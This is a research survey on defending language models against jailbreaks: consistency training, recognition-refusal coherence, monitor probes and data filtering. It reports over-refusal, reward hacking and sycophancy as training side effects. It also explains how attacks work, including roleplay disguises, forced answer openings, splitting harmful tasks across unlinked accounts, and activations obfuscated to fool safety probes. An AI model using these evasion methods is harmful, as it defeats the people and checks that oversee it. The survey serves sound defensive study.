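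Before training any activations to match, the researchers tested whether matching them would help. They gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. While the model read each question, they replaced its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion, a technique called activation patching.

The unpatched model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Patching only layer 20 raised this to 65%, and patching every layer raised it to 86%. The patching stopped when the model began to answer, so the model could still attend to the suggestion while answering. This and ordinary mistakes may explain why it still gave the suggested answer 14% of the time with every layer patched.

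Patching is impractical as a defence because it needs a plain version of every prompt that arrives. Activation consistency training tries to build the same effect into the model's weights. Its loss is the average squared distance

$$\left\|h_{t,l}(x_{\text{disguised}})-h^{0}_{t,l}(x_{\text{plain}})\right\|^2$$

over layers $l$ and token positions $t$, where $h$ is the residual stream of the model in training and $h^0$ is that of a frozen copy of the original model. Training on all positions made the model behave erratically, so the researchers used only the final tokens that the two prompts share.

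In a small example with one layer, two numbers per activation and two shared tokens, the activations are (3, 4) and (2, 0) on the plain prompt and (1, 4) and (2, 1) on the disguised prompt. The squared distances between matching tokens are 4 and 1, so the loss, which is their mean, is 2.5. Training moves the disguised prompt's activations towards the plain prompt's. The model never receives a target answer, because the loss covers only the prompt.

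The disguise determines which tokens the prompts share. If it adds text before the request, the prompts share the whole request, including its last token, where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness. If it adds text after the request, the prompts may share only the tokens that the chat software adds at the end. Activations there reflect refusal more than harmfulness, so the training could restore refusal without restoring the model's recognition of harm.

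### Results on jailbreaks

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues disguised harmful requests, for example with roleplay or by hiding them among harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 pairs per model. They tested the trained models on two sets of disguised harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, using both familiar and new jailbreaks, and on 191 harmless prompts that look harmful.

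The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off. The DPO baseline uses the model's answer to the plain prompt as the preferred response and its answer to the disguised prompt as the rejected one.

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, average of both sets | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Activation consistency | 52.2% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
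| Output consistency | 2.9% | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both together | – | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 5.8% | 73.8% |

Output training stopped almost all of the attacks on ClearHarm, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts. The choice of training pairs helps explain these refusals. The researchers kept only plain requests that the model refused, so every target answer was a refusal. Because the model never saw a disguised harmless request that it should answer, it could reduce the loss partly by refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. The researchers left out disguised harmless requests to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding them would reduce over-refusal.

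It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from consistency. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash rather than its own answers, the average attack success rate still fell to about 12.5%, and the model answered 85% of the harmless prompts. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from training on refusals of disguised requests, whichever model wrote them.

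Combining the two methods made no clear difference. The activation loss had a very small weight in the combined training, and the researchers suspect that the output loss dominated it. The experiment therefore does not show whether a better-balanced combination would help.

How well activation training worked depended heavily on the model. The next table gives attack success rates on ClearHarm.

| Model | Untrained | Activation consistency | Output consistency |
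|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% |

Activation training did little to reduce the Gemma models' willingness to answer harmless prompts, and both Gemma 3 models answered every harmless prompt in one of the two test sets. The researchers speculate that this training teaches a model to recognise fewer unsafe prompts, but with fewer false alarms. They also noticed that after activation training, Gemini more often explained its refusal, or stayed in an assigned role while withholding the harmful information.

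### Similar answers from different representations

Training a model to give the same answer to two prompts does not necessarily make it represent them more similarly. In sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, Irpan and colleagues tracked the output loss and the activation loss under each kind of training. Output training moved the activations on the two prompts further apart. Activation training brought them closer but barely reduced the output loss.

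The two trained models resisted sycophancy about equally well, even though their representations differed. The original model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 62.1% of the time, and this rose to 74.0% after output training and 73.3% after activation training.

As a simplified example, suppose a model refuses whenever the first of two numbers in its activation exceeds 3. The plain request is at (5, 0) and the disguised one is at (1, 0), so the model refuses the first and answers the second. The distance between them is 4. If training moves the disguised request to (5, 6), the model refuses both, but the distance grows to 6 because it depends on both numbers, while refusal depends only on the first.

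The opposite result has a similar explanation. The output loss scores the exact wording of the whole answer, so a model can switch from the wrong option to the right one without making the recorded wording much more probable.

The activation loss compares the trained model's activations on the disguised prompt with the original model's activations on the plain prompt. If the researchers plotted this loss, the growing distance could reflect a shift in the activations on both prompts together rather than a wider gap between them. Comparing both prompts within the trained model would show whether that gap grew. The experiment also tested only sycophancy in one small model, so it doesn't show how output training affects the recognition of harm.

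Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, repeated the experiment on the same model and got similar loss curves. They also measured which direction each method shifted the model's activations on identical prompts. Activation training and two new variants, which match MLP activations and attention patterns, shifted them in similar directions. In a middle layer, the average cosine similarities between these shifts were about 0.75 for the attention output and 0.79 for the MLP output. The similarity between output training's shift and the other three was near zero in that layer, and between −0.22 and −0.45 in a later one.

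This confirms that the methods change the model differently, but not that they lead to the same behaviour. In the replication, output training did not reduce sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B. Before output training, the user's suggestion made the model 52.0 percentage points more likely to choose the suggested answer. This effect was 52.4 points after output training and 0.1 points after activation training. The evidence that different internal changes can produce equally good behaviour therefore still comes from the original experiment.

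Output training can also hide an influence that it fails to remove. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* examined questions on which a misleading cue had changed the model's answer to a wrong one. In both models tested, output training made the response much less likely to mention the cue. The recorded answer to the plain question never mentions a cue, so the loss penalises any mention of one, even an accurate statement that the cue affected the answer.

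The paper's alternative, rate matching, trains only how often the model follows the cue. Suppose the model picks the wrong option in 40% of its answers with the cue and 5% without it. Each answer to the prompt with the cue gets the reward

$$-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

where $p$ is 0.40, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.05, and $T$ is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Following the cue earns −0.21 and resisting it earns +0.14, whatever else the response contains. On cues that it had not trained on, this method reduced sycophancy at least as well as output training and mostly preserved the model's mentions of the cue. The experiments didn't include jailbreaks.

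### Models that are consistently unsafe

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one, so Irpan and colleagues had to leave out harmful requests that the model answered when asked plainly. Their paper warns that this training can otherwise make a model "consistently *unsafe*".

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested a similar risk by first fine-tuning some open models to reward hack (exploit flaws in how a task is scored) and others to be sycophantic. Consistency training reduced reward hacking by 55.2 percentage points with activation training and 48.5 with output training, but sycophancy rose by 18.8 and 10.0 points, respectively.

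Sycophancy increased more reliably with activation training, which reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. Output training reduced it in 7 of 20, which is compatible with chance. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from the 2025 results to the models' initial behaviour. The models in the earlier study usually answered plain prompts without sycophancy, whereas these models were already sycophantic, and their answers to plain prompts often contained the behaviour the training was supposed to remove.

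They also measured compliance with harmful requests, and included several other kinds of consistency training. The average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with an increase in 489 of 494 runs. Consistency may not be the cause, since Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal.

### Later tests on jailbreaks

Output training has not always had a large effect on jailbreaks. When Gautam and colleagues tested it on five open models, the average attack success rate went from 35% to 36% on ClearHarm and also barely changed on two other sets. They had far less training data, with 65 to 175 usable harmful requests per model, which may explain much of the difference.

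Matching attention patterns worked better on average, lowering the attack success rate on ClearHarm to 27%. The rate fell by about half in the two Gemma models but rose from 6% to 27% in Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything before training.

The choice of method matters most for attacks that force the answer to begin with particular words. These words can't change the activations on the prompt, so activation training has nothing to correct. Gautam and colleagues adapted output training to these attacks. At every position in the forced opening, they trained the model towards the token probabilities it would have had at the start of its answer. They also added a little ordinary refusal training. Before training, the forced openings raised compliance by 52 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 36 points in Gemma 3 27B. After training, they had no effect on compliance with the 50 test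 requests.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) tested consistency training against adaptive attacks by using reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. Attackers succeeded almost every time against five undefended reasoning models. After activation training, their success rate fell to nearly zero against three of the five. Output training also helped, but much less reliably, although it had ranked above activation training in 2025.

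Shah and colleagues point out that output training has to cover a reasoning model's whole chain of thought, which may run to thousands of tokens. Their activation training covered only the six or so tokens that the chat software adds, because the disguises reworded the entire request and left the plain and disguised prompts with no other tokens in common. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced the activation-trained model's reasoning with compliant reasoning from the undefended version, and the model still refused.

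They also found a single direction at these tokens that accounts for much of the defence. Adding it to the original model made that model refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made that model comply with them again. They interpret activation training as mapping disguised requests onto the model's existing representation of the underlying harm. But the training acts on the tokens where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal, and the direction behaves like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. The model may simply have learned to prepare the same refusal for plain and disguised requests, whether or not it represents both as harmful.

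Output training can also withstand adaptive attacks if the model practises on its own responses. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model answer the disguised request while a frozen copy, which saw only the plain request, scored each token of that answer. The score for a token $y_t$ is

$$\log \pi(y_t\mid x_{\text{disguised}})-\log \pi_0(y_t\mid x_{\text{plain}})$$

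where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy, and both probabilities also take the earlier tokens of the answer into account. If the model gives a compliant opening word a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives it 0.006, the score is about 4.6, and training makes that word less likely. If the model gives a refusal word 0.3 and the copy gives it 0.9, the score is −1.1, and training makes the word more likely.

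Across three models, this version withstood about 99% of adaptive attacks, compared with 87% for standard output training. It also largely avoided the loss of ability that standard training sometimes caused, which reached 28 points on a mathematics test. Han and colleagues used standard output training as the baseline in their jailbreak tests, so their results don't show whether training a model on its own responses protects it better than matching its activations does.

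## Why can a coherent model still be jailbroken?

HARC and consistency training both left some jailbreaks working. Better training might stop those too. But even a model that refused every request it represented as harmful could be jailbroken with harmful requests that it didn't represent as harmful, and attackers have several ways to produce those.

### Recognised and unrecognised requests

In any successful jailbreak, the model either recognised the request as harmful or failed to. The attack success rate is therefore the sum of two terms,

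$$P(\text{harmful answer})=u\,a_u+(1-u)\,a_r$$

where $u$ is the share of attempts in which the model doesn't recognise the harm, $a_u$ is the share of those attempts that it answers, and $a_r$ is the share of recognised attempts that it answers. Recognition-refusal coherence sets $a_r$ to zero, which removes the second term and leaves the first as it was.

The numbers in this example are invented.

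| 1,000 attempts | Number | Answered without coherence | Answered with perfect coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised | 300 | 270 (90%) | 270 (90%) |
| Recognised | 700 | 420 (60%) | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 270 |

Coherence prevents 61% of the successes here, though real figures could be better or worse. Zhao and colleagues' detector would put about three quarters of the successful persuasion jailbreaks of Qwen2 in the second term.

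A 27% success rate is still high if an attacker can try again. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.73^{10}$, or about 96%. To keep that chance to 5%, the model would have to answer at most about 0.5% of attempts. Real attempts are not independent. Ten versions of the same disguise will tend to fail together, which helps the defender, but an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance than 96%.

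The example also assumes that attackers don't change their methods. Once recognised requests stop working, they have a reason to disguise the harm. If this raised the number of unrecognised attempts from 300 to 600, the coherent model would give 540 harmful answers. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) models a similar shift with the same formula, but its hidden variable is whether the model is in a harmful or a safe mode. Each mode has a fixed probability of producing harm, and the examples in a prompt affect the output only by making one mode more likely. Similarly, an attacker can raise $u$ without changing how the model treats either kind of request.

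### Harm that the model does not represent as harm

Some harmful requests go unrecognised because the training didn't cover them well enough. HARC's trained models, for example, still grouped requests disguised as code with harmless ones. More examples would probably help, but no collection can be complete. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes the set of harmful intents as "unknowable in advance", so nobody can give a monitor the full list, and developers choosing training data have the same problem. A question about one function in a popular program may be routine until somebody discovers a security flaw in it.

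A model can generalise from the harms it has seen, so it may recognise harms missing from an incomplete list. But people also disagree about what belongs on the list. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, acknowledge that whether something counts as harmful depends on cultural, legal and social norms, although their theory classifies every subject as either harmful or not. For example, advice on getting round internet censorship may be illegal in one country and ordinary in another. A perfectly coherent model that applied one country's standard could still answer requests that count as harmful in the other.

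Other requests are harmful only because of what the user plans to do with the answer. A school technician and a poisoner might both ask which cleaning products are dangerous to store together. If they use the same words, the model has the same internal state for both, so it has to answer both or refuse both, however well it recognizes harmful requests.

### Harm spread over innocuous requests

Attackers can divide a harmful task into individually harmless requests. They may end up with the same information or working program that a jailbreak would have given them, although this isn't strictly a jailbreak, because the model never answers a request it would otherwise refuse.

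Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) conclude in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing anything malicious. They used a capable, well-aligned model for the difficult but innocent parts of a task and a weaker model with poor safeguards for the easy but malicious parts. The combination produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone.

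Attackers have also done this outside the laboratory. Fortune (2025) reported that a group had manipulated Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic, human operators chose the targets and built a system that used Claude Code to carry out the attack. They divided it into small tasks that seemed innocent and didn't give Claude the full context. Anthropic calls this a jailbreak, so the term sometimes covers more than the strict definition.

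*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) attributes the problem to the fact that pieces of knowledge depend on each other and have both good and bad uses. Someone who can't get one answer may therefore be able to work it out from others. The paper argues that making a model robust to jailbreaks gives "a false sense of safety", and that a proper defence will make the model less useful to harmless users.

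Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove a version of this claim. Imagine two situations in which a company receives exactly the same requests from what look like unrelated users. In one, the users really are unrelated. In the other, a single attacker controls all the accounts and combines the answers elsewhere. Anything the company computes from the requests, including the model's activations, is the same in both situations. In the notation of information theory,

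$$I(D;H)\le I(D;X)$$

where $X$ is the requests, $H$ is the activations computed from them, $D$ is whether someone combines the answers, and $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the requests reveal nothing about $D$, the activations can't either. A coherent model bases its refusals on its activations, so it must behave identically in the two situations.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten defences on tasks that models refuse as a whole but allow in parts. Each defence could block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. This result depends on the company being unable to tell that the attacker's accounts belong together, since it can stop this kind of attack when it can link all of the attacker's requests.

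Real attacks may also not meet the proof's assumption that every part of a divided task is innocuous. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that an agent working through such a task typically does some harm, such as accessing credentials, before the step that completes the plan. A coherent model would refuse those harmful steps if it recognised them as harmful. Coherence therefore gives some protection against divided attacks, but none when every part really is innocuous.

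### Coherent and harmful

A model that represents nothing as harmful has perfect recognition-refusal coherence, because it never recognises a request as harmful and then answers it. In the formula, $u$ is 1 and the success rate is $a_u$, which could be 100%. A model that is consistent across prompts could also have a 100% success rate, as Irpan and colleagues warned.

Measures of how far a model's behaviour could slip have a related weakness. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, developed a "Latent Vulnerability Score" for how much safety a model loses when someone slightly changes its activations. For one prompt, the score is

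$$\frac{\max(0,\;S(y)-S(y'))}{\log(1+\|\delta\|)+0.0001}$$

where $S$ rates how harmless an answer is, $y$ is the normal answer, $y'$ is the answer after the change, and $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change. If the rating falls from 3 to 1 after a change of size 19, the score is 2/3.0, or about 0.67.

Jiang and colleagues also applied the measure to models that they had openly trained to be harmful. These models scored near zero, the best possible result, because their normal answers had no safety to lose. The researchers therefore interpreted the score alongside the model's ordinary behaviour, and a measure of coherence would need the same check.

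### Agreement on the tested inputs

Nobody can test a model on every input, so developers would have to infer coherence from a sample. Even if they chose prompts at random, a model that fails on 5% of them would have a 4.6% chance of passing sixty tests in a row ($0.95^{60}$). Attackers deliberately look for the inputs that the tests missed.

Jiang and colleagues showed in June 2026 how misleading such tests can be. They started with safety-trained versions of three small models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They trained a copy of each to refuse harmful requests as usual, but to comply when the researchers added a particular vector to the activations in one middle layer. The vector was only 6% as long as a typical activation. The training also kept each copy's ordinary answers close to the original's.

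The altered models passed the static tests, which observe a model without changing it. They refused plain harmful requests at least as often as the originals did. Under ready-made jailbreaks, the altered Llama did worse than the original but the altered Gemma did better, so these results gave no consistent warning sign. For each model, a probe trained on the original to separate refusals from compliant answers was almost perfect on both the original and altered versions.

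Tests that changed the models internally gave very different results. Each table cell gives the original model's result first and the altered model's second.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Harmful answers after a small optimised change to activations | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Harmful answers after a push towards the harmful model's activations | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |
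| Average fine-tuning steps to reach 80% harmful answers | 10.0, 5.0 | 16.7, 5.0 | 25.0, 5.0 |

Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what static tests can certify and what an intervention can bring out. The optimised changes are the best evidence for it, because the search for them didn't start with the direction that the altered models had learned to respond to but still found a way to make the models comply. The push does use that direction, so it mostly confirms that the training worked. Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time.

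Another experiment located the problem in the altered model's activations. The altered model refused the harmful prompts, but when the researchers copied its middle-layer activations on those prompts into the original model, the original gave harmful answers to 17% of them for Gemma, 55% for Llama and 43% for Qwen. When they copied in the original model's own activations instead, the rates were 0%, 2% and 13%.

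The probe missed this because it read activations from the middle layers during the answer, while the difference the researchers later found was at the last token of the prompt. To see it, they needed a harmful version of the same model for comparison, which an ordinary auditor might not have. A coherence audit could also fail if it measured the internal state in the wrong place.

The altered Llama was also easier to attack through text alone. An automated search for jailbreaks succeeded on 52% of 25 requests, compared with 16% for the original. The researchers tested only one model this way and don't claim that text alone is generally enough to exploit the weakness.

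The researchers built these models deliberately, so the results show that an audit gap can exist, but not that ordinary training creates one. To look for natural cases, they ran the same tests on five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one of which had already had its safety training removed. None of the other four showed a large gap. Qwen 2.5 7B showed a small one, complying with 16 of 60 harmful requests when pushed in the harmful direction and 8 when pushed in a random direction. This is somewhat reassuring, but five models are too few to establish how common the problem is.

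### Changes to the weights or activations

The original models in the table, which had ordinary safety training, also gave mostly harmful answers after 10 to 25 steps of harmful fine-tuning. Training for coherence doesn't prevent this, as the quick reversal of HARC showed. Coherence depends on the model's particular weights, and someone who can download those weights can change them.

Companies that keep their weights private can prevent direct changes of this kind, but they can't fully control the activations, which depend on what users type. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) shows that attackers can make activations look harmless to detectors while models still produce harmful answers. If a model's refusals depended on a signal that attackers could suppress in this way, the attacks would move requests from the recognised group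 to the unrecognised one.

### Low probability is not zero

Training makes a behaviour less likely but rarely makes it impossible. A model that almost always refuses recognised requests may still answer some, and an attacker can search for a prompt that makes it answer often. In the formula, $a_r$ could be close to zero on average but high for the prompts an attacker chooses.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such prompts exist under certain assumptions. They describe the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture,

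$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

where $P_-$ is a badly behaved component, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour.

The theorem needs $\alpha$ to be above zero. It also needs the bad component to have an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$ after any prompt, and the two components must remain distinguishable. That means that as text from the bad component gets longer, the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence stays above some number $\beta$. Then for any $\epsilon>0$, however small, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$. A prompt of this length, in sentences, is enough:

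$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

The proof uses the way a prompt changes the weights of the components. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad component relative to the good one are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A sentence more typical of the bad component raises these odds, on average by a factor of at least $e^\beta$. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the length of the prompt and soon become high even if $\alpha$ is tiny.

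For two behaviours in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. With $\log(1/\alpha) = 18$, $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives (18 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.3 sentences. Making the bad component a million times rarer would add less than three sentences. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B Chat, behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, roughly as the theory predicted.

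The condition that $\alpha$ is above zero is easy to meet, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, and so to nearly every behaviour. The stronger assumption is that the model contains a component that behaves badly whatever the prompt and stays distinct from the rest. Wolf and colleagues can't extract such a component from a real model, so they used a separately fine-tuned model as a stand-in. The behaviours they tested were agreeableness and opposition to immigration, not help with weapons. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long and accurate set of harmful instructions.

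Su and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with different assumptions. They divide a prompt into a harmful subject, which stays the same, and the surrounding request, which an attacker can rewrite. They assume that rewriting can move the model's distribution over answers a certain distance towards harmful ones. The chance that an attacker can find a jailbreak is then at least

$$1-\gamma_s(1-\Phi)$$

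where $\Phi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the attacker's reach and the share of possible answers that are harmful, and $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training concentrates the model on very safe answers. If $\Phi$ is 0.9 and $\gamma_s$ is 2, the chance is at least 80%. But if $\gamma_s$ is 20, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing. Su and colleagues call jailbreaking "unpreventable" under reasonable assumptions, but their theorem leaves room for a model that is concentrated enough on safe answers.

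The 2023 theorem also assumes that nobody changes the model while it is running. Several of its authors examined what happens without that restriction. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, prove that steering can guarantee good behaviour against any prompt if it is strong enough. The average score is at least

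$$\tanh(c\,r+\operatorname{arctanh}B_0)$$

where $B_0$ is the score without steering, $r$ is the steering strength, and $c$ depends on the model and on how cleanly the steering separates good answers from bad ones. With $B_0=-0.5$ and $cr=2$, the score rises to at least 0.90. Steering also disturbs unrelated abilities. For small amounts of steering, the benefit grows in proportion to the strength and the harm to helpfulness in proportion to its square, so a little steering can be worthwhile.

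This guarantee requires the steering to distinguish good answers from bad ones in the model's final layer. The proof doesn't apply if the model's representations don't separate them, so the guarantee, like coherence, depends on recognition.

A different guarantee avoids recognising harm altogether. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, add a second model trained only on text about the subject a chatbot is meant to discuss. The system releases an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens only if the main model's probability for it is at most $2^{kN}$ times the second model's, and it makes up to $T$ attempts. The probability of giving that answer is then at most

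$$2^{kN}\,T\,G(y)$$

for every possible prompt, where $G(y)$ is the second model's probability for the answer and $k$ sets how strict the rule is. Because the second model never sees the prompt, an attacker can't influence $G(y)$. If it gives a 20-token answer a probability of $2^{-160}$, and $k$ is 5 and $T$ is 1, the bound is $2^{-60}$.

This doesn't contradict the 2023 theorem, because the system no longer releases everything the main model produces. The method suits a chatbot with a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about health. A general assistant needs to discuss chemistry, computer security and medicine, so a second model trained on all those subjects would also rate many harmful answers as plausible. The bound also applies to each answer separately, and a harmful idea can be expressed in a vast number of ways.

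### Can refusal depend only on harm?

If a model were perfectly coherent, changing a request it recognised as harmful would make it less likely to refuse only if the change made the request seem less harmful. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) studies small changes to the input that move the model towards answering even though it still interprets the request as harmful. The paper calls these changes refusal-escape directions.

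Suppose an input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The model's estimate of harm depends only on $x_1$, but its tendency to refuse is $2x_1-x_2$. Increasing $x_2$ makes a refusal less likely without changing the estimate of harm, so (0, 1) is an escape direction. To be coherent, the model would have to stop using $x_2$ in its decision whenever the request is harmful. It may still need $x_2$ to answer harmless requests well.

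Chen and colleagues prove that these two demands can be incompatible. They assume the model's computations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Two real-analytic functions that agree on any small region agree everywhere in the connected region where both are defined. The attention and MLP layers would need to follow one formula on harmful inputs to remove every escape direction, and another on harmless inputs to keep the model useful. If the formulas differ, no single set of weights can match both exactly.

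The theorem rules out perfection under its assumptions, but it doesn't show how large the remaining weakness has to be. A model might come very close to ignoring everything but harm on harmful requests and still behave well on others. For example, the function $\tanh(50x)$ is also analytic, yet it is almost constant away from zero, at about −1 whenever $x$ is below −0.1 and about +1 whenever $x$ is above 0.1.

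The experiments also don't settle whether jailbreaks change how harmful a request seems to the model. Chen and colleagues examined successful jailbreaks of five models and found that almost all of the shift towards answering lay along escape directions. But they didn't measure the model's interpretation of harm independently. They assumed it followed the single input direction that most affected refusal of the plain request. An input has so many dimensions that most changes will lie outside any single direction, so the result could look much the same even if the jailbreaks did change how harmful the requests seemed.

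### Fewer successes and more refusals

Even with these limits, coherence could prevent a large share of ordinary jailbreaks. Bailey and colleagues tested probes on jailbreaks that had succeeded against Llama 3 8B. The better probes usually detected at least 90% of them, at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless examples, even though none of the probes had been trained on jailbreaks. At that rate, a model that refused everything the probes flagged would reduce the 690 successes in the invented example to 69 or fewer. Some refusals would come partway through an answer, because the probes applied to the answer worked best.

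The 6.9% success rate is close to the best case for the defense, because Wang and colleagues' probes failed badly on harmful prompts from new sources, and none of the jailbreaks in this test aimed to fool a probe. Even at that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

Coherence may also make attacks harder. With the success rates in the first example, an attacker needs 1.4 tries on average without coherence and 3.7 with it. Wolf and colleagues' formula also gives reason for modest optimism, because a rarer behaviour requires a longer prompt, and a company can limit prompt length. Hiding harm can also make the answer worse. When Bailey and colleagues hid from detectors that a model was writing database code, the code was incorrect more often.

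The drawback of perfect coherence is that the model refuses every harmless request it mistakes for a harmful one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service receives a million requests and 1,000 of them are harmful. If the model recognises 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, it refuses 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. About 92% of the requests it refuses are harmless. A less coherent model would avoid some of these mistaken refusals, because it would answer some requests despite marking them as harmful.

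Developers can reduce false recognition by requiring a stronger signal before a request counts as harmful. But some harmful requests will then fall below the threshold, and a coherent model can answer them.

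## What can close the part of the gap that coherence leaves open?

Perfect coherence still leaves the term $u\,a_u$, the harmful answers to requests that the model doesn't recognise as harmful. Developers can lower $a_u$ by removing the knowledge that a harmful answer needs, so the model can't give much harmful help even if it tries. They can lower $u$ by making the model better at recognising harmful requests. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also add a separate check that blocks any harmful answers the model produces.

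How much each approach helps depends on what the attacker has access to. An attacker who can only write prompts faces all of the company's safeguards, but one who has downloaded the weights can skip any external check and fine-tune the model to stop refusing. The main remaining obstacle is then whatever the model doesn't know.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. They dropped the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list. In one version, a small classifier readmitted some harmless documents during the last phase of training, using less than 1% as much computation as the training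 itself.

The researchers measured the remaining knowledge with questions on subjects such as virology, as a proxy for dangerous information. A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest option, so they also had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not measurably decline.

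Filtering also remained effective when the researchers tried to teach the models the knowledge that had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

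That isn't much fine-tuning for a determined attacker, since each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training data would be harder to get. The public dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise.

Filtering is less useful when the attacker can supply the missing information. The filtered models answered biothreat questions well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. An attacker who already has the right document may gain little from the model, but a model that can search for documents and combine them could still help the attacker.

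Filtering training data also suits some harms better than others. A model needs specific facts that appear in a small share of documents to help with a biological weapon, but it needs no rare knowledge to write abuse. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on data filtered for toxicity were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than models trained on unfiltered data.

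### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the nearby subject they wanted to keep. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and they replaced these with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict.

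Token filtering made the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, about as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Document filtering made it only about as poor as an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology, but showed no decline in subjects further from medicine.

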